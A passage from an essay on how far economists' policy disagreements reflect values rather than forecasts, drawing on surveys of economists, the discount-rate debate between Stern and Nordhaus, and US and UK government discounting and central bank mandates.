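The bigger doubt is that the "values" questions may not have measured values. Fuchs and colleagues accept that one could equally call the answers non-specific policy preferences. Asking whether the government should redistribute more income is similar to asking whether it should raise welfare benefits, so it is not very surprising that the answers are correlated. Support for redistribution can also depend on a forecast. Two economists with the same priorities might answer differently because one of them expects redistribution to reduce crime or keep families together.

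One pair of questions helps partly separate disagreement about facts from disagreement about values. When asked to assume that redistribution did not harm efficiency, the public economists moved about 16 points towards more redistribution on a 100-point scale, and the labour economists moved about 12. Some of their reluctance therefore came from the loss of efficiency they expected. But they still disagreed about how much redistribution there should be under that assumption, and forecasts of lost efficiency can't explain the remaining disagreement.

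So an economist's general outlook was a better guide to the policies she favored than her specific forecasts were. The survey doesn't show how much of that outlook was values and how much was broad beliefs about how society works. Friedman could rightly say that such beliefs are also open to evidence, but a better estimate of job losses would not change them.

### Panels that agree

Economists look far more united in other surveys. Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, examined the answers to 80 statements that the University of Chicago's business school had put to a panel of eminent economists from seven top American departments. Only 6 per cent of the answers opposed the prevailing view, and on 32 of the statements none did. This count is generous because it treats uncertain economists as part of the consensus. On a stricter count, 30 per cent of the answers differed from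 the most common one.

The panel agreed most where economists had done the most research. When a question had a large literature, the share of answers against the consensus was 8 percentage points lower than when it had none, and the share of uncertain answers was 25 points lower. The panel split most evenly over whether cheap gas from fracking would significantly increase American exports. Fracking was a new subject with few studies, and the question had no obvious partisan side.

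Gordon and Dahl also tested whether the panel was divided into conservative and liberal camps. They picked out the statements on which one answer suited a strong believer in markets and the other suited someone worried about inequality or market failure. If the panel had been divided this way, some members would have consistently given the first kind of answer and others the second. They found no more of this pattern than chance would produce.

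All this fits Milton Friedman's picture of a profession that agrees as evidence accumulates. But the fracking statement is a forecast, and so is another that Gordon and Dahl discuss, about whether the Federal Reserve's policies would add a percentage point to growth. Agreement about forecasts may not extend to policy. In an earlier survey by Victor Fuchs, 50 leading health economists largely agreed about what determines health and what drives health spending, but disagreed widely about health policy. Their small factual disagreements seemed to play no part in their disagreement about policy.

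Some researchers also doubt that the Chicago panel was free of camps. Javdani and Chang (2023) report in *Who said or what said?* that Van Gunten and colleagues analysed the same answers with a different model and found a consistent ideological dimension. Economists who stood further apart on it tended to differ in party ties, departments and social circles. The two findings are compatible, because panel members may accept the same conclusion on most questions and still lean in different directions, with one agreeing and another merely uncertain.

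Questions about what the government should do tend to divide economists more. *An Amazing Consensus among Economists*, Bet On It's reply to Gordon and Dahl, cites a survey that asked economics professors seventeen questions about increasing government intervention. Just under half of the professors opposed a higher minimum wage. Those who voted Democratic and those who voted Republican sometimes gave much the same answers but were often far apart.

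More recent surveys have found a good deal of agreement, including on policy. *Shifting Perspectives* (Kosnik, Whitehead and Haab, 2025) cites a general survey by Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez, which found that economists had come to agree more in recent decades, especially about fiscal and macroeconomic issues. Kosnik and colleagues surveyed environmental economists in 2023 and found a majority view on 69 per cent of their questions. Of those surveyed, 97 per cent rejected the idea that unregulated markets supply the right amount of public goods, such as clean air. On a much more political question, 81 per cent opposed reducing the power of the Environmental Protection Agency.

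Environmental economists may agree on such things because they know the same facts, because they have similar values, or both. In this sample, 77 per cent called themselves liberal, up from 60 per cent in a similar survey in 2012, and fewer than 4 per cent leaned conservative. Only 192 of the 1,208 people who received the survey gave usable replies, so the respondents may not be typical even of their own field. If nearly all of them would give up the same amount of factory output for a cleaner river, a survey would show a consensus, but they might have held that view before they studied economics.

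They agreed much less about what a government should do with the money it raises from pollution taxes or permits. That depends largely on who ought to get it, which is a question of priorities.

An international survey has produced similar results. The University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Do Environmental and Natural Resource Economists Around the World Agree?* (2026) gives early figures from 193 economists in Europe, Asia, Africa, Latin America and Oceania. A majority took the same side on nearly three quarters of the questions, and taxes again caused the most disagreement. More than 90 per cent agreed that people should meet their present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. Few people would object to that principle, but it doesn't determine how much a government should spend today for the sake of people in 2100. Economists who accept it still disagree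 about the discount rate, which sets how much future benefits count against present costs.

### The name on a statement

Friedman's hope that evidence will settle disputes requires people to be willing to change their forecasts when the evidence changes. He warned that experts as well as laymen are tempted to bend their findings to fit what they already want. Franco Modigliani, another leading American economist, thought Friedman himself was an example of this. In the 2019 working paper version of their article, Javdani and Chang quote Modigliani as saying in 1977 that he and Friedman might look at the same evidence and draw different conclusions, because Friedman was so certain that government intervention was bad.

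In an experiment on economists' impartiality, Mohsen Javdani and Ha-Joon Chang asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how far they agreed with 15 statements by prominent economists. The wording of each statement was the same for everyone, but some participants saw the name of a mainstream economist, some saw the name of a less orthodox one and some saw no name.

Attributing a statement to a less orthodox name instead of a mainstream one reduced economists' agreement with it by about 7 per cent, or 22 per cent of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much answers vary). Removing the name reduced agreement by about 11 per cent, or 35 per cent of a standard deviation. Yet 82 per cent of the same economists said that people should judge a statement only by its content.

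It can be reasonable to trust a claim more when it comes from a reliable person, and mainstream economists may have earned that trust. If a mainstream name carried useful information, economists who didn't see one should have been less confident in their answers, and specialists in the subject should have relied on it less than others did. Javdani and Chang looked for both patterns and found neither. The name's effect also varied a great deal with the respondent's politics, which is hard to explain if everyone was just looking for a reliable source.

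These tests make the innocent explanation less likely, but ideology and respect for authority could both help explain the results. On average, economists agreed more with statements attributed to unorthodox sources than with statements given no source, which looks like respect for authority. Javdani and Chang think such respect accounts for most of the effect of removing sources, and ideology for most of the effect of changing them.

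Many of the statements concerned fairness, inequality or the proper way to do economics. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a name can sway an economist's judgement, but weaker evidence that her values affect her forecasts. It doesn't show whether someone who cares more about wages than jobs will predict fewer lost jobs. Fuchs and colleagues found that economists' values and estimates went together slightly more often than chance would explain, but they couldn't tell whether the values had influenced the estimates or the other way round.

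### Seventy-one teams with the same data

A more direct test is to give researchers with different politics the same data and question. Nate Breznau and two colleagues did this with 158 researchers in 71 teams, who tested whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Beforehand, the researchers said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams estimated 1,253 statistical models, and the estimated effects ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

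The original analysis found that the researchers' characteristics did not explain these differences. Borjas and Breznau (2026) re-examined the results in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* and disagreed. They found that teams in favour of immigration tended to report that it increased support for social programmes, and teams against it tended to report the opposite. Five choices about how to set up the analysis accounted for about two thirds of the gap, without anyone having to fabricate data. They argued that the original analysis had missed the effect because it held those choices constant, when it was through those choices that the teams' politics influenced the results.

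Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, replied that the finding depends on a coding error. They say Borjas and Breznau's classification of researchers' disciplines effectively removed 80 results from four teams that didn't fit the hypothesis. When they restored those results, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant. According to Stats and Society's *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, Auspurg and Brüderl tried 84 versions of the analysis and found a significant positive effect only in the original and two close variants. In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau deny that they made an error and stand by their conclusions.

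The finding that politics makes experts with the same data disagree is too shaky to rely on, and experts who have the study's data dispute it. Before any adjustment, the average results of the two camps hardly differed, and the gap became large only when Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' disciplines. More than four fifths of the researchers were sociologists or political scientists, so the study would be weak evidence about economists even if the finding held up.

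### Who becomes an economist, and when

Javdani (2025), in *Engendering Pluralism in Economics*, found that male and female economists with similar training weigh growth against equality differently, which one would not expect if that training taught them how to weigh the two. He used the 2017–2018 survey that had contained the experiment with names. Women were more likely than men to support government intervention and to worry about inequality and the power of large companies. These gaps hardly changed when he allowed for a wide range of personal and professional characteristics. They shrank when he also allowed for political ideology, since more of the women were on the left, but they did not disappear.

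Male and female economists agreed to some extent about regulation and corporate power but split over company profits, personal responsibility and how far success depends on merit. Only about 15 per cent of the people Javdani contacted took part, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. Still, the results suggest that a government could make a panel of economists care more about equality by appointing more women to it, even if the new members knew exactly as much economics as the men they replaced.

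Economists' interests have also changed over time. Galiani, Gálvez and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Efficiency and Equity Framing in Economics Research*, used a large language model to classify 27,464 journal articles from 1950 to 2021 by whether they framed their subject in terms of efficiency, equity or both. The focus on efficiency grew until the late 1980s and then declined. Attention to equity increased after 1990, especially in applied work and studies of particular policies. By 2021, articles at least partly about equity were about as common as articles purely about efficiency.

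Economists can discuss equity in an article without saying how much output it is worth, so these figures show what they paid attention to, not what weights they would choose. They may also have had good reasons to write more about equity, such as growing inequality or better data on incomes. But the shift did not come from a discovery that equity was worth more than economists had thought. Galiani and colleagues found a similar shift after 1990 in American presidents' introductory letters to their annual economic reports. Economists may have influenced the presidents, or both may have responded to the same public mood.

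What economists choose to study affects a government even if it asks them only for facts. If few of them study what losing a job does to a family, parliament will hear mostly about wages. Max Weber thought that science couldn't show what is worth knowing, and Andre and Falk (2025), in *What's Worth Knowing?*, found that about 8,000 economists had very different opinions about it. But most wanted research to be more relevant to policy, even if it became less rigorous about cause and effect, and they underestimated how many of their colleagues agreed.

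### Counting opinions and testing expertise

A minister who asks economists whether to raise the minimum wage will get more than one answer, and better forecasts alone probably wouldn't change that. This is a problem for a technocrat who tells governments simply to do what economists recommend. But surveys like these can't settle step 3 of the incoherence argument, because they don't show whether economists learn anything about priorities from their training.

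It would help to know whether people's priorities converge as they study economics. Javdani and Chang cite research by David Colander, who argues that graduate training makes students more conservative, and a study by Allgood and colleagues that links undergraduate economics courses to later party membership and political donations. But a change in politics isn't necessarily a gain in knowledge. A student might turn against the minimum wage because she has learned that it destroys more jobs than she thought, which is a change in her forecast, or she might only have picked up her professors' attitudes, in which case she knows no more about priorities than before.

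A better survey would supply the forecast, asking economists to assume that a higher minimum wage will raise the pay of a million workers by £1,800 a year and eliminate 20,000 jobs, and then asking whether the government should go ahead. The question about redistribution without any loss of efficiency was similar, and the answers still differed. Researchers could also put the minimum-wage question to first-year students and the public. If nearly all the economists gave one answer while the students and the public were split, defenders of technocracy would have some evidence that economists learn something about priorities, but they would still need to say what economists had learned and why it was right.

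Such a survey could also ask for the lowest number of raises that would justify one lost job. If nearly all economists answered between 40 and 60, they would disagree only about proposals in that range, and a government could usually ignore their differences. If their answers ran from 10 to 100, the government's choice of economist would decide many more policies.

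## How far disagreement about values changes policy, shown by the discount rate

It is usually hard to tell how much of a policy dispute comes from values and how much from forecasts. They are easier to separate in disputes over the social discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a government marks down future costs and benefits. A short formula calculates the rate from two value judgements and a forecast, and researchers have asked experts about each.

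Suppose that emissions from a coal plant will cause $1 million of flood damage in 100 years, and a government wants to know how much it is worth spending today to prevent it. If the discount rate is r, the answer in dollars is

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{(1+r)^{100}}$$

At a discount rate of 2 per cent, $1 million a century from now is worth about $138,000 today, and at zero it is worth the full million. Because the discount compounds every year, a small change in the rate makes a large difference over a century.

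### The Ramsey rule

The British mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey asked in 1928 how much of its income a country should save. His answer led to a rule that economists now use for discounting:

$$r = \delta + \eta g$$

The first term, δ (delta), is pure time preference, the rate at which people's well-being counts for less the later they live, even if they are no richer than we are. If δ is 1.5 per cent, the well-being of someone alive in 100 years counts for less than a quarter as much as ours. At 0.1 per cent, it counts for about nine tenths as much. Ramsey thought δ should be zero and called anything else "ethically indefensible".

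The second term multiplies η (eta) by g. η describes how fast extra income loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar counts half as much when it goes to someone with twice the income, and if η is 2, a quarter as much. This is the inequality aversion in Atkinson's formula, applied to people who live at different times. The growth rate, g, is how fast consumption per person will rise. At 2 per cent a year, people in 100 years will be about seven times as rich as we are, so an extra dollar will do less for them. At that growth rate, a dollar loses about 2 per cent of its value each year for this reason if η is 1, and about 4 per cent if η is 2.

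So g is a forecast, but δ and η are ethical judgements, at least when a government uses the rule to decide what it owes later generations.

The other side of the equation, r, is the return on safe investments. The two sides are equal when a country saves the right amount. If investments earned more than δ + ηg, the country would do better to save more. An economist can therefore look for a discount rate in financial markets or build one from ethical judgements and a growth forecast, and much of the dispute is about which side to start from.

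Under this rule, a government that cares more about inequality will do less for the future, because it expects people in the future to be richer. If it expects incomes to shrink, it will do more. With δ at 0.1 per cent, η at 2 and consumption falling by half a per cent a year, the discount rate is minus 0.9 per cent, and the $1 million of damage counts as nearly $2.5 million today.

### Stern and Nordhaus

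The British economist Nicholas Stern used the rule in a 2006 report on climate change for the UK government. He set δ at 0.1 per cent, η at 1 and growth at 1.3 per cent, which gives 0.1 + 1 × 1.3 = 1.4 per cent. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, set δ at 1.5 per cent, η at 2 and growth at 2 per cent, which gives 1.5 + 2 × 2 = 5.5 per cent. The flood damage is worth about $249,000 today at Stern's rate and $4,700 at Nordhaus's. Stern called for deep cuts in emissions at once, while Nordhaus wanted modest cuts that would become stricter over time.

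The gap is slightly smaller if growth slows. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) gives Nordhaus's long-run rate as 4.5 per cent, the rate his ethical numbers imply if growth is 1.5 per cent. The damage is then worth about $12,300, still a twentieth of Stern's figure.

Stern and Nordhaus disagreed about growth as well as ethics. Combining each man's ethical assumptions with both growth forecasts gives an idea of how much each disagreement matters.

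| | Growth of 1.3 per cent | Growth of 2 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Stern's δ and η | 1.4 per cent: $249,000 | 2.1 per cent: $125,000 |
| Nordhaus's δ and η | 4.1 per cent: $18,000 | 5.5 per cent: $4,700 |

Stern's figure would have fallen by half if he had accepted Nordhaus's forecast, and by a factor of nearly fourteen if he had accepted Nordhaus's ethical parameters instead. Their dispute is therefore mostly about values, whereas Milton Friedman expected policy disputes to be mostly about predictions.

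Stern set δ low mainly because he thought that being born later doesn't make a person matter less. He left it slightly above zero because humanity might not survive, and 0.1 per cent a year amounts to roughly a one in ten chance of extinction within a century. His choice of η is harder to defend. The Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta pointed out that in a simple economy where capital earns 4 per cent and technology doesn't improve, Stern's numbers imply that people should save 97.5 per cent of their income, which hardly anyone believes. Raising η to 2 would halve that figure, but it would also raise Stern's discount rate to 2.7 per cent.

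### Whether the market can settle it

Nordhaus chose δ and η so that the formula would match the returns investors actually earn. He didn't claim to have a better moral theory than Stern, but he complained that Stern was deciding for everyone else, perhaps "stoking the dying embers of the British Empire".

There is also a good practical argument against Stern's low discount rate. If investments earn 5.5 per cent a year, a government can cover $1 million of flood damage in 100 years by investing about $4,700 today. If it instead spends $249,000 today on preventing the damage, it gives up an investment that would have grown to about $53 million, which the people Stern wanted to help might well have preferred.

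But somebody has to make that investment and leave it alone for a century. If the government spends the money on tax cuts instead, the flood victims get nothing, even though their ancestors could have compensated them. The Kaldor-Hicks test has the same weakness.

Market returns also come from the choices of people alive now. A woman saving for retirement decides how to spread her income over her own life, and her great-grandchildren have no say. A government can decide to weigh future people as her savings seem to imply, but that decision needs a value premise that can't be derived from interest rates.

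It also isn't clear which market rate to use. Nordhaus used the return on capital in general, which includes a reward for taking risks. Drupp and colleagues cite figures showing that government bonds around the world earned about 1.8 per cent a year above inflation between 1900 and 2016. At that rate the flood damage is worth about $168,000, much closer to Stern's answer than to Nordhaus's.

Even an undisputed market rate would fix only the sum of the two terms, δ and η times the growth rate. With growth of 2 per cent, a rate of 5.5 per cent fits either a δ of 1.5 per cent and an η of 2 or a δ of 3.5 per cent and an η of 1. But if growth falls to 1 per cent, the first pair gives a rate of 3.5 per cent and the second 4.5 per cent. The market argument is best taken as a reminder to anybody setting a discount rate that money spent on the climate could do good elsewhere.

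### What the experts recommended

Drupp and colleagues wanted to know whether Stern or Nordhaus was more typical. In 2014 they contacted 627 economists who had published on discounting in leading journals. More than 200 replied, and 185 of them gave numbers. The researchers asked each economist to imagine advising an international organisation on public projects whose effects would last more than 100 years.

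| | Lowest | Median | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference, δ (per cent) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.10 | 8 |
| Loss of value of extra income, η | 0 | 1 | 1.35 | 5 |
| Growth forecast, g (per cent) | −2 | 1.6 | 1.70 | 5 |
| Recommended discount rate (per cent) | 0 | 2 | 2.27 | 10 |

The most common answer for δ was zero, but only 38 per cent of the economists put it at 0.1 or below. That falls short of the "broad consensus" the IPCC had claimed for a rate at or near zero.

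The recommended rates ran from 0 to 10 per cent, a wider gap than the one between Stern and Nordhaus, and these economists disagreed about both facts and values. In a rough calculation that holds the other terms at their averages, a typical difference of opinion about δ changes the discount rate by 1.5 percentage points, one about η by 1.4, and one about growth by 1.2. The ethical terms, δ and η, together matter more than growth, but even if a government could settle the ethics, it would still face a wide range of growth forecasts.

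Only 36 of the economists recommended the rate that the Ramsey rule gives for their own answers on δ, η and g. On average, the economists recommended a rate 1.2 percentage points lower than the rule implied. Some said that growth is uncertain, so it is prudent to do more for a future that might turn out poor. Others expected unspoilt nature to become scarcer and therefore more valuable. Economists who gave a higher η did not recommend significantly higher rates.

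The weight an economist gave to justice towards future generations and to returns on financial assets was a better guide to the rate they recommended. One who relied only on financial returns would typically recommend a rate 2 percentage points higher than one who relied only on justice, enough to change the value of the flood damage about sevenfold. Economists who disagree about these weights are also disagreeing about values, although the weights don't appear in the formula.

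The economists agreed much more when Drupp and colleagues asked for the lowest and highest rates they would be comfortable recommending. Seventy-seven per cent would accept a rate of 2 per cent, and 92 per cent would accept some rate between 1 and 3 per cent. Fifty-eight per cent would accept Stern's rate of 1.4 per cent, and 31 per cent would accept Nordhaus's rate of 4.5 per cent.

### Philosophers with the same number

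Two of the three terms are ethical, so it seems odd to ask only economists. For *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, Nesje, Drupp and colleagues sent the same questions to 46 philosophers who had written about discounting, and 29 replied. The philosophers' average recommendation was 2.27 per cent, the same as the economists' average, and their median was 2.4 per cent. All but one of those who gave a range would accept 2 per cent.

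That is a small group, because only 15 of the philosophers gave any numbers. The rest mostly wrote comments, and one did not expect the survey to "provide meaningful results". Philosophers who object to any discounting were probably less likely to name a rate, so the figures may overstate how many philosophers support 2 per cent.

The philosophers' reasons differed from the economists'. The philosophers' median δ was zero, and they wanted governments to give justice an average weight of 78.5 per cent, compared with 61.5 per cent for the economists. Economists who disliked the Ramsey rule usually wanted to improve it by adding uncertainty or the rising value of nature. Philosophers more often wanted to replace it, for instance with a rule that later generations must inherit an environment in good condition. One philosopher opposed any discounting of wrongful harm to future people, such as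 harm from climate change.

Not all the philosophers supported a δ of zero. One argued that we may, and sometimes must, care more about people who are close to us, and drew on the Confucian idea of a love that weakens over a few generations. On this view, δ starts positive and falls to zero for the distant future.

The two groups' typical values also lead to almost the same climate policy. Nesje and colleagues put the median answers for δ and η, from people who had given both, into an updated version of Nordhaus's climate model. The medians were 0.5 per cent and 1 for economists, and 0.075 per cent and 1.25 for philosophers. With either pair, the best policy in the model limits warming to about 1.4°C by the end of the century, and a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 does slightly more than $200 of damage.

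### Agreement without shared values

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of result an incompletely theorised agreement. Two people can agree to protect an endangered species even if one cares about God's creation and the other about future medicines. Such agreements are very useful to governments. They also weaken the argument from contested values, because people who disagree about which values should take priority may still agree on what to do.

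Economists in the first survey expected growth of 1.7 per cent on average. With that forecast, the median economist's values give a discount rate of 0.5 + 1 × 1.7 = 2.2 per cent, and the median philosopher's give 0.075 + 1.25 × 1.7, which is also 2.2 per cent. The philosophers care more about people in the distant future, which lowers their rate, but they also care more about inequality, which raises it by the same amount.

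This agreement depends on the growth forecast. If growth were only 0.5 per cent, the economists' values would give a discount rate of 1 per cent and the philosophers' values a rate of 0.7 per cent. The economists would then value the flood damage at $370,000 and the philosophers at $498,000. Agreement of this kind can therefore disappear when the facts change, even if everyone's values stay the same.

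The present value of the flood damage also varies widely within the range that over 90 per cent of the economists could accept, from about $370,000 at 1 per cent to about $52,000 at 3 per cent. A $20,000 sea wall would pass at any rate in that range, and a $500,000 one would fail at all of them. A $100,000 wall would pass only at rates below about 2.3 per cent, so the median economist, at 2 per cent, would build it and the median philosopher, at 2.4 per cent, would not.

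The disagreement matters much less over shorter periods. If the flood were due in 20 years, the damage would be worth $820,000 today at 1 per cent and $554,000 at 3 per cent. A government can plan most roads and hospitals without deciding exactly how much future generations count, but it can't plan nuclear waste storage that way.

Experts who accept the same rate may also be compromising, and still disagree about which rate is right. Drupp and colleagues asked which rates people would be *comfortable* recommending, and an economist who believes in 1 per cent might be comfortable with 2 because she knows that many of her colleagues want 3. The experts' answers for δ are better evidence of their ethical views, and those answers hardly converged.

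There is also no neutral way to combine the experts' answers. Suppose half of them recommend 1 per cent and half 3 per cent. The average rate is 2 per cent, which makes the flood damage worth $138,000. But averaging the values of the damage at 1 and 3 per cent gives $211,000, which corresponds to a rate of about 1.6 per cent. Drupp and colleagues cite work by Freeman and Groom showing that the right way to combine the answers depends on whether the experts disagree about values or are uncertain about forecasts, and they are doing both. A committee could vote, but the result would depend on who sits on it. Economists based in Europe recommended 1.9 per cent on average, and those based elsewhere 2.6 per cent. Moving from the lower rate to the higher one would cut the value of the flood damage by about half.

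Drupp and colleagues defend a role for specialists because they have spent far more time on the subject than other people have. That is a reason to trust them on the parts that are hard to understand, such as how to allow for uncertain growth, but, as with the case for moral expertise generally, it gives much less reason to trust their δ. Some of the experts said so themselves. One economist thought that economists have "very little special expertise in knowing the 'right' number", and one philosopher wanted the public to settle the rate through political debate.

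### What governments did with the number

American agencies have to compare the costs and benefits of major regulations, following guidance called Circular A-4 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The 2003 version told them to use both a 3 per cent discount rate, based on government bonds, and a 7 per cent rate, based on the return to private capital. It also let them add a lower rate when a regulation would affect later generations. The flood damage is worth $52,000 at 3 per cent and about $1,200 at 7 per cent.

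In April 2023 the Biden administration published a draft of Circular A-4 that lowered the main rate to 1.7 per cent. Xie's *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* records that the final version, in November, raised it to 2 per cent. According to Bergeson and Hutton, the method was almost the same as in 2003, with newer figures. On that account, officials cut the rate from 3 to 2 per cent mostly because bond yields had fallen, rather than because they had decided to care more about future generations. Officials also dropped the 7 per cent rate, which was a bigger change.

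Economists disagreed about the revision. One of the experts OMB asked to review the draft recalls in *What OIRA peer reviewers advised regarding notable proposed updates to Circular A-4* that the reviewers mostly thought the changes to discounting were ill-advised. Another reviewer, Cordes (2026), thought research had advanced enough since 2003 to justify a substantial update. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank that criticised the draft, described the discount rate in its *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget* as a normative choice by the analyst.

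In January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the guidance and bring back the 2003 version, with its rates of 3 and 7 per cent. Some experts doubted whether the order was lawful, according to *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* by EDGI, a group that campaigns for public access to environmental data. EDGI also defends the 2 per cent rate by saying that experts in economics and philosophy widely back it, but the surveys show only that most respondents would accept it. In March 2026 OMB issued new discount rates for leases and cost-effectiveness studies, but they do not apply to regulations (OMB 2026).

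Another order from January 2025 concerned the social cost of carbon, an estimate of all the damage that one more tonne of carbon dioxide will do, discounted to the present. The estimate depends heavily on the discount rate. Nesje and colleagues note that raising the rate from 3 to 7 per cent cut the figure by a factor of seven when the first Trump administration recalculated it, while New York State raised its own figure from $40 to $125 by using 2 per cent instead of 3. The 2025 order criticised the calculation for "politicization" and for making the American economy uncompetitive, and directed the Environmental Protection Agency to consider dropping it from federal decisions. The University of Chicago's Kent Clark Center asked its panel of economists whether dropping it would substantially improve American competitiveness, and the median answer was "disagree". That answer is a forecast,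 so a government can't use it to decide how much to care about future generations. Some states still use the concept, and Pope (2026), in *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?*, reports that it appears in the Virginia governor's new energy plan.

An elected president is entitled to change the discount rate, and people who want politicians to set priorities can hardly object to that in principle. But the president made this change through an order that replaced one technical document with an older one, without asking voters how much their descendants should count. Few people would guess that the difference between the two documents could decide whether a sea wall gets built.

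Britain went the other way. Its Treasury had used 3.5 per cent, made up of a δ of 0.5 per cent, an η of 1 multiplied by growth of 2 per cent, and 1 per cent for risk. Freeman and Groom, two economists who had worked on both surveys, reviewed the rate for the government. Their *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) cut the growth forecast to 1.5 per cent, raised η to 1.25 and subtracted half a percentage point because a rare disaster might leave people much poorer. This gave 1.875 per cent, which they rounded up to 2 after looking at bond yields, a new survey and other countries' guidance. Adding 1 per cent for risk brought the rate to 3 per cent.

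The lower growth forecast would have reduced the rate by half a point, but the higher η added back almost 0.4 points. The reviewers chose 1.25 for η partly so that the Treasury would treat inequality between generations in the same way as inequality between people alive today, for which it had been using 1.3. That is a good reason to keep the two values close, but it doesn't show that either is right. The reviewers kept δ at 0.5 per cent, based on "the best available evidence and on expert opinion", while acknowledging that some ways of thinking about welfare require it to be zero.

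Ministers didn't have to follow this advice. According to the University of York (2026), they adopted the 3 per cent rate and accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part. The change soon came up in an argument about a treaty with Mauritius, under which Britain will make payments for 99 years. An opposition MP asked how the new rate had affected the total cost. The government replied, in UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026), that the payments were still worth £101 million a year in today's money and only their present value had changed. If Britain paid exactly that amount every year and the rate stayed constant, the present value would be about £2.8 billion at 3.5 per cent and £3.2 billion at 3 per cent.

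Freeman and Groom also advised the Treasury to stop showing how the results for very long projects would change if δ were zero. They wanted each calculation to give one answer, and proposed publishing the undiscounted costs and benefits over time so that people could discuss fairness separately. Anyone who reads the whole table would learn more from it than from a second discount rate. But a minister who looks only at the answer won't learn that, with a risk-free rate of 2 per cent, setting δ to zero would raise the value of preventing the flood by more than 60 per cent.

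## Whether a central bank's mandate settles the choice between values

Most changes to a discount rate happen in technical guidance that few voters read. Setting interest rates is a better test of whether politicians can choose goals and leave the means to experts, because legislatures have written central banks' goals into law and left officials much freedom in how to pursue them.

When a central bank raises interest rates, loans cost more, people and firms spend less, and prices rise more slowly. Some workers lose their jobs. *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy* (Jens van ’t Klooster, 2020) cites an estimate that a rise of one percentage point in the American rate cuts industrial production by 4.3 per cent over two years. Prices don't change in that time, then gradually fall to 6 per cent below where they would otherwise have been. Other economists have found smaller effects, but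 most agree that the harm comes before the benefit.

### Why governments give up control of interest rates

Inflation responds to a rate cut later than employment does, so elected governments are tempted to keep rates too low. If a government cuts rates a year before an election, voters may see the new jobs before they vote and most of the inflation afterwards.

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that even a well-meaning government can have a reason to break its promise of low inflation. Suppose it promises 2 per cent inflation, and unions and employers agree on wages with that in mind. If the government then lets prices rise by 4 per cent, workers become cheaper to employ than expected, so firms hire more of them. But next time the unions expect this and ask for wages that allow for 4 per cent inflation. The country then has 4 per cent inflation and no extra jobs.

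An independent central bank is supposed to keep inflation low without any loss of jobs. Its officials don't face elections, and the law requires them to keep prices stable, so people have more reason to believe them when they promise 2 per cent inflation. If unions believe the promise, they ask for smaller raises, which helps keep inflation low.

Defenders of independence also say that central bankers understand interest rates better than ministers do, and that officials with one clear goal are easier to hold to account. Van ’t Klooster calls the patience these defenders see in central bankers "moral competency". Saying that bankers are patient is a much weaker claim than saying they have moral expertise, because a patient banker needn't know how many jobs it is right to give up for lower inflation.

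History doesn't settle the matter. Germany's independent Reichsbank contributed to the hyperinflation of the 1920s. In Britain, Margaret Thatcher's government overrode the Bank of England. According to the account van ’t Klooster cites, the government's monetary policy destroyed 15 per cent of industry and left 1.5 million workers unemployed, and this damage was largely avoidable. But that government's mistake was to fight inflation too hard, whereas the usual worry is that politicians won't fight it hard enough.

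### Blinder's proposal for taxes

Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist and recently vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, asked why this arrangement should stop at interest rates. In *Is Government Too Political?* (1997), he gave three reasons for keeping politicians away from monetary policy: it is technical, its effects are slow to appear, and its painful effects come before its benefits. He pointed out that the same is true of tax policy. He suggested that Congress could decide the broad aims of the tax system and let an independent body of experts work out the details, but he accepted that politicians should keep the decisions that depend mainly on values.

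An expert body might well produce a simpler tax code, since it would have less reason to favour particular industries. But writing the details of a tax code involves many choices about who pays. If Congress ordered the experts to raise another $10 billion without changing the share of taxes that the richest tenth pay, they could reduce the tax break for mortgages, which would hurt homeowners, or tax diesel, which would hurt people in the countryside. Both plans might satisfy the order, and knowing more about taxation wouldn't show which group ought to pay.

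A central bank that only sets an interest rate has far fewer choices of this kind. It can't charge farmers 3 per cent and dentists 5 per cent. Monetary policy is therefore better suited to delegation than taxation is, although Blinder's three reasons apply to both.

### One ranked goal or several unranked ones

The treaty that governs the European Central Bank (ECB) ranks the bank's goals. The ECB's primary goal is to keep prices stable. It must also support the European Union's general economic policies, but only if doing so doesn't interfere with that goal.

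Since 1977, American law has required the Fed to promote "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates", without ranking these goals. People usually call this a dual mandate, because long-term interest rates tend to stay moderate when prices are stable. Van ’t Klooster notes that the law gives no guidance on what to do when the goals conflict.

The European mandate looks much more precise, but it doesn't define "stable". In 1998 the ECB defined this as inflation below 2 per cent, and in 2003 it changed the definition to "below, but close to" 2 per cent. In 2021 it changed the target to 2 per cent and said that inflation below the target was as bad as inflation above it. If inflation is 1 per cent and unemployment is high, a bank using the 1998 definition can leave rates alone, while one using the 2021 definition has a reason to cut them. The treaty didn't explicitly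 give the ECB the power to choose the definition.

Legislatures can close this gap quite easily. In Britain, the government tells the Bank of England each year how it defines price stability, and New Zealand's central bank has negotiated its target with the government.

Even a numerical inflation target leaves open how quickly the bank should return inflation to it. After Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016, the pound fell and the Bank of England expected inflation to exceed its target. The Bank accepted this because it calculated that preventing it would put another 250,000 people out of work. After German reunification, the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, refused to let inflation rise and caused a deep recession. Both banks existed to keep money stable, but they made very different decisions about how much unemployment to accept.

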